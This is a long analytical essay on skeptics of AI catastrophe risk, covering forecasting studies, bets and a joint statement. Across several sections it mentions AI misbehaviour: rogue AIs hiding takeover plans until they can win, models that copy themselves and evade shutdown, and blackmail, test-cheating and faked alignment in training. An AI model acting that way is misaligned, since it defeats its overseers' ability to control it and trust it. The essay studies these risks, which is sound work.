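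Part of Thorstad's case is out of date. He invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that consistently grows exponentially, and said that nobody had offered a plausible one. METR's time horizon is now an obvious candidate, though it measures performance on certain software tasks rather than general intelligence. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024.

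The best reply to Thorstad is that a much smaller explosion would be dangerous enough. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author defend a weak version of the hypothesis, which they consider nearly as worrying for safety as the strong one and much easier to support. They also model the conditions for strong growth, which depend on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of AI's efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, but also lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. Each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. If each doubling took three times as much research as the last, it would take one and a half times as long, and progress would slow.

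A commenter disputed the example's assumption that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. The co-author imagined copying Ava, a talented engineer, and argued that the copies might well do better than new recruits, since a company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The commenter thought a few copies would help, but that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory". Researchers could test this by measuring how much a team of AI agents gains from extra copies.

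Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, makes a similar argument about the whole economy. He expects the parts that AI can't speed up to limit the overall pace. If a new drug takes two years to discover and eight to test and approve, making discovery ten times faster only shortens the process from 10 years to 8.2. He adds that slow sectors such as government tend to become a larger share of the economy, and that in many kinds of joint work the weakest performer, who will soon be the human, determines the result. Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) quotes him naming energy, regulation, limits on data and "human stupidity" as possible bottlenecks, which he expects to matter more as AI gets stronger.

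Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. He says this will make the world very different in a few decades, although after thirty years the economy would be only about 16% larger than without the added growth. He expects AI models to keep improving, so his guess doesn't come from pessimism about the technology.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Cowen what he would say to a farmer in 2000 BC who doubted, because of bottlenecks, that growth could ever reach 2% a year. Cowen replied that he and the farmer would agree that it would take a long time. They would have been right for well over three thousand years, but the farmer's bottlenecks were eventually overcome, so bottlenecks alone can't show that growth will stay near 2%.

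A more important reply for the dispute about catastrophe is that Cowen's post doesn't mention extinction or loss of control, and neither depends on an economic boom. He also makes an exception for specialised calculations that don't require the machine to work with people. Some AI research may come close to this kind of work, and proponents expect the danger to start there.

### Doubts about whether AI would turn on people and win

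The critic titotal offered no rival forecast when attacking the timeline model behind *AI 2027*, but makes a positive case in *The bullseye framework*. It compares two targets. The first, which developers are trying to hit, is an AI that doesn't want to kill or enslave everyone. The second, which titotal thinks is also very hard to hit, is an AI that could defeat all of humanity. Humanity survives if developers hit the first before anyone hits the second, and titotal expects that they will.

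According to titotal, early AI will have bugs, especially in work nobody designed it for, such as conquering the planet. Any plan for conquest would need experiments, because some problems are too complex to solve by calculation alone, and people might notice the experiments. An AI that expected a stronger rival to appear soon might rebel too early and alert everyone to the danger. Training is also unlikely to produce a fanatical AI, because developers reward systems for doing a reasonably good job in a practical amount of time.

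In one of titotal's stories, alignment goes badly at first. Only one AI in a million is friendly, but only one in a billion could take over the world, so nearly every rebellion fails. Governments and companies respond with restrictions and safety research. The share of friendly AIs rises to one in a thousand and then to a half, while closer monitoring keeps the share that could take over at one in a billion.

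On LessWrong, Seth Herd replied that titotal had argued against many particular disasters without presenting a scenario in which humanity survives in the long term. This is a little unfair, because titotal's post ends with two such scenarios. Another reader objected that if one AI fails to destroy the world, people will build a more capable one. titotal answered that a failed attempt would change the conditions for later ones. A rogue AI that killed ten million people, for example, would lead to much stricter monitoring and more money for safety.

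That answer works only if defences improve at least as fast as AI does. titotal assumes this in the story by holding the chance of a successful takeover at one in a billion while AI gets better, and doesn't say where that number comes from. The answer also relies on AIs that plot a takeover giving themselves away. An AI clever enough to expect defeat has a reason to wait, unless it fears that a rival or a replacement will arrive first. titotal has a real counter-case, but it depends on assumptions about timing that the post doesn't establish.

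Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu are more optimistic about training. They founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to enable the automation of all valuable work. On 25 November 2025 they published a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, a book they said came closer than anything else to a canonical case for doom.

Barnett and colleagues reject two of the book's premises. One is that current training methods will give AI alien preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected humans for having children but gave them a love of ice cream. Barnett and colleagues conclude instead that "you do get what you train for". They argue that evolution could only adjust the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns in life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI models, adjusts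 every connection in the network directly, so they think it's more like upbringing. For example, a person raised in a culture that universally condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

The other premise is that humanity gets only one try, because nobody can correct a superintelligence that has turned hostile. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through a long intermediate stage in which it can sometimes resist control but can't take over. They think Microsoft is in a similar position now, since nobody could easily shut it down and it couldn't easily conquer the world. During this stage, people would have time to find and fix faults, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

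A gradual approach gives people more practice, but there will still be a first time that an AI could win if it tried. The record from GPT-1 to GPT-5 comes entirely from models that couldn't. Human-like motives aren't necessarily safe either. A reader of the essay pointed out that a human who became superintelligent would probably be dangerous, because their preferences wouldn't match everyone else's. Barnett and colleagues note that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making humans more intelligent, and argue that they should therefore accept AIs that are morally similar to humans. This may expose an inconsistency in Yudkowsky and Soares's position, but it doesn't reassure people who fear both superintelligent humans and human-like AIs.

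They also respond to a book that treats extinction as nearly certain, so a reader could accept every criticism and still put the risk at 10%.

### A skeptic who concedes the direction

Williams defends what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". He doubts three predictions: that within a few years AI will do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. His first reason is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and these predictions describe the largest and fastest transformation in history.

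Williams gives an unusually full account of the evidence on the other side. In a 2022 tournament, a group of superforecasters, people with a proven record of good predictions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. In the week he wrote, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Williams says he knows of no decisive argument, so skeptics have to allow that the other side might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions. He thinks the best skeptical arguments are about speed and scale, and that proponents are still right about the direction.

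This is honest, but it leaves little of a counter-case. If self-improvement takes twenty years instead of three, people will have longer to prepare, which should lower the risk, but someone still has to argue that they will use the time well. A skeptic who disputes only the speed has given a reason to think the danger is further off, and still needs an argument like titotal's or Barnett's to show that it is small.

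### Whether Cowen and Barnett meet their own demands

Cowen asked people who worry about AI for a mathematical model, but his own post on slow take-off doesn't meet that standard. It gives a list of considerations and a numerical estimate. He writes that the standard models of economic growth "will not give us reliable answers" about AI, and he calls his half-point estimate "very much a guess". He also admits that he can't satisfactorily model why growth stays so close to 2%, although that steadiness is one of his main reasons for doubting any dramatic forecast.

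In Cowen's defence, he had asked for a model of how the world ends, and this post is about growth. He had also said that nobody should dismiss an idea merely because it lacks a model. So he is consistent as long as he lets proponents reason without one too.

Cowen does better on predictions. His forecast of a half-point rise in growth would be hard to confirm, because if annual growth typically varies by about two percentage points, detecting the rise would take roughly 64 years of data. But anyone who expects AI to cause explosive growth predicts something very different, and a few years of 10% growth would show that Cowen was wrong. His forecast is therefore a good test between him and them, but not between him and a proponent who expects a takeover before growth speeds up.

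Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares don't state their premises clearly or offer a theory that data could falsify. (In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a reply to them, a reader called S.K. says that Yudkowsky's love of metaphor hurts how people see the arguments, not whether they are true.) Barnett and colleagues' own premises are fairly easy to find, even without numbers. "You do get what you train for" is a definite claim that researchers can test by training models and looking at what they do.

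Barnett and colleagues handle the evidence much less well. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitic outbursts. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of it is distinctly human, so it supports a "human drives" theory better than an alien one. But humans have done nearly everything, so almost any misconduct would fit. They accept that models can act in alien ways when people feed them strange inputs designed to trip them up, but say this tells us little about superintelligence because it has no reason to face such inputs. They therefore count human-looking failures as support for their theory without counting alien-looking ones against it. They accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of the same fault, making a theory that fits whatever happens.

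They could fix this by saying in advance what alien behaviour in ordinary use would look like. They could also put a date and a number on their expectation that developers will keep finding and correcting faults. They do say that the most plausible risks already have precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and gaming a test, but that claim is too vague to score.

Barnett's remaining demand was for a text that represents the other side, and he doesn't claim to have written one for his own side. In the comments on the essay, he answered readers who suspected that the prospect of a fortune had shaped his views. He said he had formed them before he was in a position to profit much, and he described himself as one of very few people who have engaged deeply with the arguments for AI risk and still work openly to accelerate AI. Neither his motives nor the rarity of his position affects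 whether the essay is right, but a proponent who refuted it would, by Barnett's account, have answered a position that few people hold.

### Reasons that compete with each other

Other skeptics reject the expectation behind Barnett's company. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or whether they are possible, and that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. He calls recursive self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch". Each of these skeptics doubts one part of the proponents' story, and often accepts a part that another skeptic doubts.

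| Skeptic | Doubts that | Accepts that |
|---|---|---|
| Newport | AI companies are able to build superintelligence | Trying to build it can do harm |
| Thorstad | Self-improvement will quickly lead to superintelligence | AI may approach human intelligence (for the sake of argument) |
| Cowen | AI will transform the economy quickly | AI models will keep improving |
| titotal | AI will be able to defeat humanity before people make it safe | A rogue AI may do enormous damage |
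| Barnett and colleagues | Training gives AI alien goals, and people get only one try | AI will sometimes be able to resist control |
| Williams | Change will be as fast and as large as proponents expect | Proponents are right about the direction |

Thorstad and Cowen both rely on bottlenecks, and one person could hold both views. Newport's and Barnett's views are much harder to combine. If Newport is right that AI companies are many breakthroughs away from superintelligence, the safety of today's models is weak evidence for Barnett to use, because the later machines will work quite differently. Newport, in turn, has little ground for his confidence if today's methods are about to automate most work.

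One person can still use both kinds of reason. Suppose a skeptic sees a 40% chance that progress stalls before AI becomes dangerous, and a 50% chance that it continues and AI stays safe. These outcomes exclude each other, so the chances add up to 90% and leave a 10% risk of catastrophe. But the skeptic is then claiming that if progress doesn't stall, AI has about an 83% chance (50 out of 60) of staying safe. The skeptic has to defend that figure without relying on arguments for a stall.

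Two skeptics who reject each other's reasons can't combine their confidence in this way. Maya is 90% sure that progress will stall, but thinks catastrophe is 50% likely if it doesn't. Tom thinks a stall is only 5% likely because AI is improving fast, but he is 95% sure that people can control whatever they build. Each puts the overall risk at about 5%.

| Whose view the reader takes | Chance of a stall | Chance of catastrophe if there is no stall | Overall risk |
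|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's | 90% | 50% | 5% |
| Tom's | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Maya's on a stall, Tom's on control | 90% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Tom's on a stall, Maya's on control | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| The average on each question | 47.5% | 27.5% | 14% |

Both skeptics arrive at 5%. A reader who accepts the more reassuring of their answers to each question gets 0.5%, while one who accepts the more alarming answer each time gets 48%. A reader who is sure that one skeptic is right about everything, but doesn't know which, can keep the 5%. But a reader who finds them equally persuasive on each question separately gets 14%, nearly three times either skeptic's estimate.

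A long list of people who think the risk is low is weaker evidence than it looks when their reasons conflict. Williams counts Cowen, Narayanan, and Barnett's co-authors Erdil and Besiroglu as responsible skeptics, but a statement that combined all their reasons would express a confidence that none of them has defended. All skeptics could accept a single text only if it left out their reasons, and then proponents would have no argument to answer.

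### Several statements instead of one

Skeptics can rightly reply that proponents also disagree among themselves. The reader who thought a superintelligent human would be dangerous called the argument about alien preferences a "red herring", though Yudkowsky and Soares base their book on it. Suppose one proponent gives a 20% chance to a takeover by AI with alien goals and none to any other route, while another gives a 20% chance to disaster from human-like goals and none to disaster from alien ones. We can't add their estimates to get a 40% risk. A proponent who cites many worried experts has to check whether they are worried about the same thing.

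But disagreement about routes does less damage to a case for danger. A reader who finds those two proponents equally persuasive gives each route 10% and still gets a total of 20%, because one route is enough for a catastrophe. Skeptics have to deal with every route. However, when proponents disagree about a step that all the routes share, such as whether anyone can build superintelligence, they have the same problem as Maya and Tom.

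A separate statement for each kind of skeptic would be more practical. One would argue that AI will stop short of dangerous abilities, as Newport believes. Another would argue that change will be slow enough for people to stay in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay fits here, with support from Cowen and Thorstad. A third would argue that AI can advance quickly and remain safe, which is closest to Barnett's view. Skeptics who think nobody can know what will happen have no forecast to state.

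The nearest thing to a skeptics' canon so far is a reading list in *Against Doom and Pause AI*, where segyges gathers essays by several writers, starting with one by 1a3orn, and says the order is purely a matter of preference. The list helps a newcomer find the arguments, but a proponent can't learn from it which arguments a given skeptic relies on, or what that skeptic would conclude if one of them failed.

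Separate statements would meet Barnett's demand for a text to answer, provided that skeptics said which one they accepted. They would also make it easier to see when someone changes position. A skeptic who expected progress to stall and then watched it continue could fairly switch to the argument from control, but only with as much confidence in control as they had expressed beforehand. Each statement would therefore need a second number, the risk of catastrophe if its main reason is wrong. Newport would need to say how dangerous superintelligence would be if the companies did build it.

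## What happened when skeptics were asked to set out their reasons

In the spring of 2023, eleven skeptics estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe and then said what their estimate would be if particular things happened by 2030. They were half of the participants in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The project is the most thorough of several tests of whether skeptics narrow the dispute by stating their reasons, or at least help to show where it lies. If they do, that is an argument for asking them to state their reasons.

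### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried researchers

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project for eight weeks. According to Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute chose skeptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in a relevant field. The eleven people in the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

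The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned experts from organisations such as DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for the cruxes of their disagreement.

At the start, the median skeptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public were reacting to AI after GPT-4's release. The skeptics' arguments therefore explain little of even this small change.

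Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well either. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists closely matched the arguments the other group gave for its own view. Participants knew the arguments they disagreed with, though they may have missed something deeper than a summary can show.

The study counted as an existential catastrophe only extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The 0.12% therefore excludes some outcomes that proponents fear, such as billions of people living under the permanent rule of machines. When asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median skeptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%.

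### How they looked for cruxes

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent ten minutes forecasting each of the 33 most promising, and about an hour on each of four questions. For each one, they estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the risk if it happened. The researchers then calculated what each person's risk estimate should be if it didn't happen.

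An event that would terrify everyone makes a poor crux if nobody expects it, because people will probably learn nothing from waiting for it. The researchers therefore scored a question by how much of a person's uncertainty the answer would remove on average. Someone who gives the catastrophe a probability p has an uncertainty of

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is zero for a person who is certain and highest at 50%. If U is the catastrophe and C is the candidate crux, the value of the question is

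H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U | C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U | not C))]

Suppose Alice puts the risk at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would put the risk at 28% if it did and 15.7% if it didn't. Finding out whether it did would remove about 2% of her uncertainty on average, roughly as much as the concerned group's best questions did for its median member. When the researchers chose the best question for each individual, the median reduction was 5% for the concerned group and 10% for the skeptics.

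A second score measured how much closer learning the answer to a question would bring two people who disagree. The strongest crux on this score was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation in the wild. In two slightly different wordings, it was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The next best crux ranked first for seven pairs.

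Even so, learning whether METR finds these abilities would close only about a twentieth of the gap. Blake, a skeptic, starts at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant, starts at 22.9% (both names are aliases). If METR finds the abilities, Yael goes up to 30.5% and Blake barely moves, so they end up further apart. If it doesn't, Yael comes down to 19.4%. Both think the second outcome is more likely, so on average their gap of nearly 23 points shrinks by about one. It shrinks mainly because concerned people would become a little less worried if METR didn't find the abilities.

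The table gives the median answers for some of the other questions.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, skeptics | Risk if it happens, concerned | Risk if it happens, skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| An AI, unasked, writes software better at writing AI and deploys it without permission | 10% | 2% | 30% | 0.21% |
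| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |

The first row contains a real commitment, because the median skeptic named, years in advance, an observation that would multiply their estimate by ten. They could not have promised much more. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, so someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%.

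The second row is more surprising. Recursive self-improvement is central to the dispute between Alexander and "AI as Normal Technology", yet the median skeptic here would put the risk at only about one in 500 if an AI improved AI without permission. Economic growth mattered even less, as whether the American economy grows by 4% a year until 2030 made no difference to the median person in either group.

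Of the questions that would be settled before 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics would take notice if superforecasters became worried, but the median skeptic would learn nothing from alignment researchers changing their minds. One skeptic said of those researchers, "They seem to think very differently to me". Answering the question about alignment researchers would, on average, widen the disagreement between the groups more than answering any other.

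### What divided them

Someone at 0.12% must strongly doubt at least one step of the argument. The skeptics in this project did expect AI to become capable. Their median forecast was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. But they thought the remaining tasks might matter a great deal, and that an AI would also need robots or other physical abilities before it could take power. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450.

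The skeptics also doubted that a powerful AI would want to kill everyone, or could easily do it. Blake pointed out that people dislike cockroaches in their kitchens but have never tried to eradicate them from the whole Earth. The concerned participants replied that an AI need not hate people to kill them. It might do so to take the resources they use, to remove a possible threat, or as a side effect of an enormous building project. These arguments depend on the AI's goals, and the skeptics saw no reason to expect goals that required killing everyone.

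The groups were much closer over a longer period. The researchers asked about a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The concerned group gave these a 40% chance over the next thousand years, and the skeptics gave them 30%. The concerned group put most of that risk before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over the centuries. Several skeptics also objected to the idea that they weren't worried. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, since "both forecasts easily cross the threshold".

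Rosenberg and colleagues think the remaining disagreement goes beyond AI. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from what happened to large animals after humans reached their continents. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary.

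A concerned participant called Teshi noticed that both groups were multiplying probabilities, but for opposite outcomes. Skeptics listed everything that has to go wrong for humanity to die out and got a small number. Concerned participants listed everything that has to go right for humanity to survive and got a fairly small number too. If extinction needs four things with a 20% chance each, its probability is 0.16%, and if survival needs three things with a 60% chance each, its probability is 22%. The two should add up to 100%, since humanity must either survive or die out, but 78% is missing. At least one list therefore leaves out other routes to the same result, and the two sides could usefully check each other's lists for them.

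The numbers have limitations. The organisers chose twenty-two people for disagreeing, and so small and selected a group can't represent everyone who disagrees. Few cruxes scored clearly better than the next. Conditional forecasts were also unstable. Given ten minutes, the median concerned participant estimated that two AI disasters with a rising death toll would put the risk at 37%. When concerned participants spent an hour on a similar question, their median answer was 17%, below their original estimate of the risk. They mostly said that particular policies would hardly affect their estimates, but some lowered their estimates during the project because policymakers had begun to take notice.

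Adversarial collaborations in other fields don't reliably end in agreement either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars it covers described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies together, while the forecasters had only each other's arguments. Most of the evidence the forecasters named won't be available until 2030.

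The participants forecast whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude seems to settle that question, unless the resolution criteria are unusual. The median skeptic had given this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, so the skeptics came closer. This doesn't help them much in the larger argument, because their estimate of the risk was almost the same whether or not AI solved such problems. The METR question is open until the end of 2030. METR's autumn 2026 study of Anthropic doesn't settle it, because that study measured the pace of research instead.

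### The tournament and the missed gold medal

The skeptics' low estimates first appeared in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Ezra Karger, one of its organisers, explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that policy debates assume these risks are large enough to matter, but people rarely state their own estimates, and the organisers wanted to make those estimates visible. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, did not materially change either group's estimates. Critics blamed this on flagging discussion and a shortage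 of machine-learning experts, and the institute designed the later collaboration partly to test those explanations.

The tournament also included questions about the near future. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, scores the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved. Four of those 38 were about what AI would be able to do.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
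|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, earlier than either experts (2030) or superforecasters (2035) had expected. By the odds formula used for the burning room, this result favours the experts' picture of AI progress by 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly four to one. Multiplying the ratios for all four rows would give about 65 to one, but that would count much the same surprise four times, because AI's rapid improvement explains all four results.

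Across the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasts were better than a simple rule that nothing would change. On clean energy, the experts' optimism made them less accurate. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and clean energy, but it happened only in AI.

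The Olympiad result gives only limited reason to distrust a 0.12% estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that a skeptic sees a 10% chance of dangerously capable AI by 2100 and a 1.2% chance that such an AI would cause a catastrophe, which multiply to 0.12%. If the result convinced this skeptic that dangerously capable AI is certain by 2100, the estimate would rise only to 1.2%, still far below 20%. The rest of the gap depends on what a capable AI would do and how people would respond, and a mathematics competition can't settle either question.

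However, a skeptic can't entirely confine the error to the first figure. The belief that things change slowly also supports the hope that society will have time to notice a dangerous AI and react. If the skeptic misjudged the speed of progress by relying too much on that belief, they should also reconsider the second figure.

So far the institute has found no link between accuracy on the short-term questions and views about existential risk. The most accurate quarter of forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the others. This is a weak test, because many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and many were about unlikely events that did not happen. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

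Giving numbers did at least make the mistake visible. The gold medal is much harder to explain away for skeptics who gave it a 2.3% chance than for one who had only written in 2022 that AI was overrated.

### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its own probabilities and offered prizes for arguments that changed them. It estimated a 15% chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI, assuming someone develops AGI by 2070. It offered $500,000 for an argument that moved this estimate below 7% or above 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%.

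The request was unusually clear about how strong a skeptic's argument had to be. Lowering the probability from 15% to 7% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 to one, and lowering it to 3% takes nearly six to one. The request also put some of the work on the proponents, who had to commit themselves first. But FTX collapsed in November, before the deadline for entries, and the fund's staff resigned, so the contest never showed whether a prize of half a million dollars would produce a convincing counter-case.

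Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes for essays on when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. It gave six awards, and most of the winners argued for later arrival or lower risk. In one of the two top entries, Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish argued that people who expect either enormous wealth or extinction within a few decades have less reason to save, which should raise real interest rates, and that rates had not risen accordingly. In the other, Quintin Pope denied that human evolution gives any reason to expect AI to become suddenly capable and escape its training, an argument close to the one Barnett and his co-authors later used. David Wheaton won a second-place prize for an essay that put the chance of a model faking good behaviour in training at under 1% by default.

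The contest showed that skeptics will write careful arguments when somebody asks and pays. It is weaker evidence that those arguments persuaded anyone. The judges said they did not endorse everything in the winning essays, and Open Philanthropy's announcement gave no estimates from before and after. The winners gave different reasons, so their essays do not make a single case. Open Philanthropy separately gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its tournament report, which Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its own view of AI.

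### Bets and rival scenarios

The AI Futures Project asked people who disagreed with *AI 2027* to write their own scenario or to bet. In a round-up of reactions written a few weeks after publication, the project reported that it had confirmed two bets and found one rival scenario, which used *AI 2027* as a starting point.

In the scenario, by a writer called Yitzi, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The forecasters answered that they had allowed for such shocks. If three shocks were independent and each had a 30% chance, there would be a 66% chance of at least one but only a 3% chance of all three. Like titotal's "Slopworld", Yitzi's story isn't a counter-case, since it only postpones superintelligence and the forecasters found the rest of it "pretty scary".

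In one of the bets, Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2028. In the other, Jan Kulveit bet that by April 2028 *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, "What 2026 looks like". Kulveit pays $800 if wrong and collects $100 if right, so the forecasters' side is worth taking only if *AI 2027* has at least an 11% chance of being at least as accurate as the older forecast. The team member who wrote the round-up thought the team was giving money away.

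Most of the other bets offered were about whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. The forecasters soon had enough of those and asked for conditional bets on what would follow if one did. Much of the written criticism was also about speed. Steve Newman, for example, criticized the forecast that AI would make research about 250 times faster. If some share of the work can't be accelerated, the overall speedup can't exceed one divided by that share, so a 250-fold speedup is possible only if that share is at most 0.4%. Ryan Greenblatt replied that the forecast assumes AI researchers better than the best humans at every part of the job, which would leave a shortage of computing power as the obstacle worth arguing about. Someone could take either side of this argument about speed and still believe either that the resulting AI would be safe or that it would eventually lead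 to disaster.

### What both sides could sign

On 12 November 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan published a joint statement with three of the *AI 2027* forecasters, including Kokotajlo and Lifland. It came out of a workshop that July, where members of both teams spent two days looking for a strong disagreement about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

The statement has eleven points of agreement, and much of it depends on the concept of "strong AGI", meaning AI that learns, adapts, works alone and coordinates at least as well as the best humans, and does virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both teams expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably in 2029. They also thought strong AGI probably would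 not arrive before 2029, though the forecasters agreed "only barely".

Some of these shared predictions soon looked doubtful. Both teams expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. A year after they wrote, there was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though people can argue about whether mathematics counts and how independently Claude worked. Both teams also expected that automating parts of AI research would speed it up, but not dramatically. Eleven months later METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, which counts as dramatic under Anthropic's own policy. If a shared prediction fails, it counts against both teams, and more heavily against the one that was more confident in it.

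The two teams agree on more policy than readers of their original texts might expect. Kapoor and Narayanan, who had written that controlling AI doesn't seem particularly hard, agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect. Both teams want people to treat every system as possibly misaligned and to keep today's AI away from autonomous control of critical systems. They support independent audits and whistleblower protection, and they agree that rapidly improving AI in secret could be catastrophic. Kapoor and Narayanan signed this without changing their forecast, and a government could act on all of it without deciding who is right about superintelligence.

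The teams did not settle whether people could control superhuman AI without aligning it. Kapoor and Narayanan think other safeguards will help manage it, but the forecasters expect those safeguards to fail. The forecasters also think a company could reach strong AGI by automating its own research, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan think strong AGI needs long experience of the real world, which would slow its development. The two teams said they were working on measurements that would show early which future was coming.

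Kapoor and Narayanan did state one condition under which their normal-technology view would fail, more plainly than in their essay or later guide. They accept that the view will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade.
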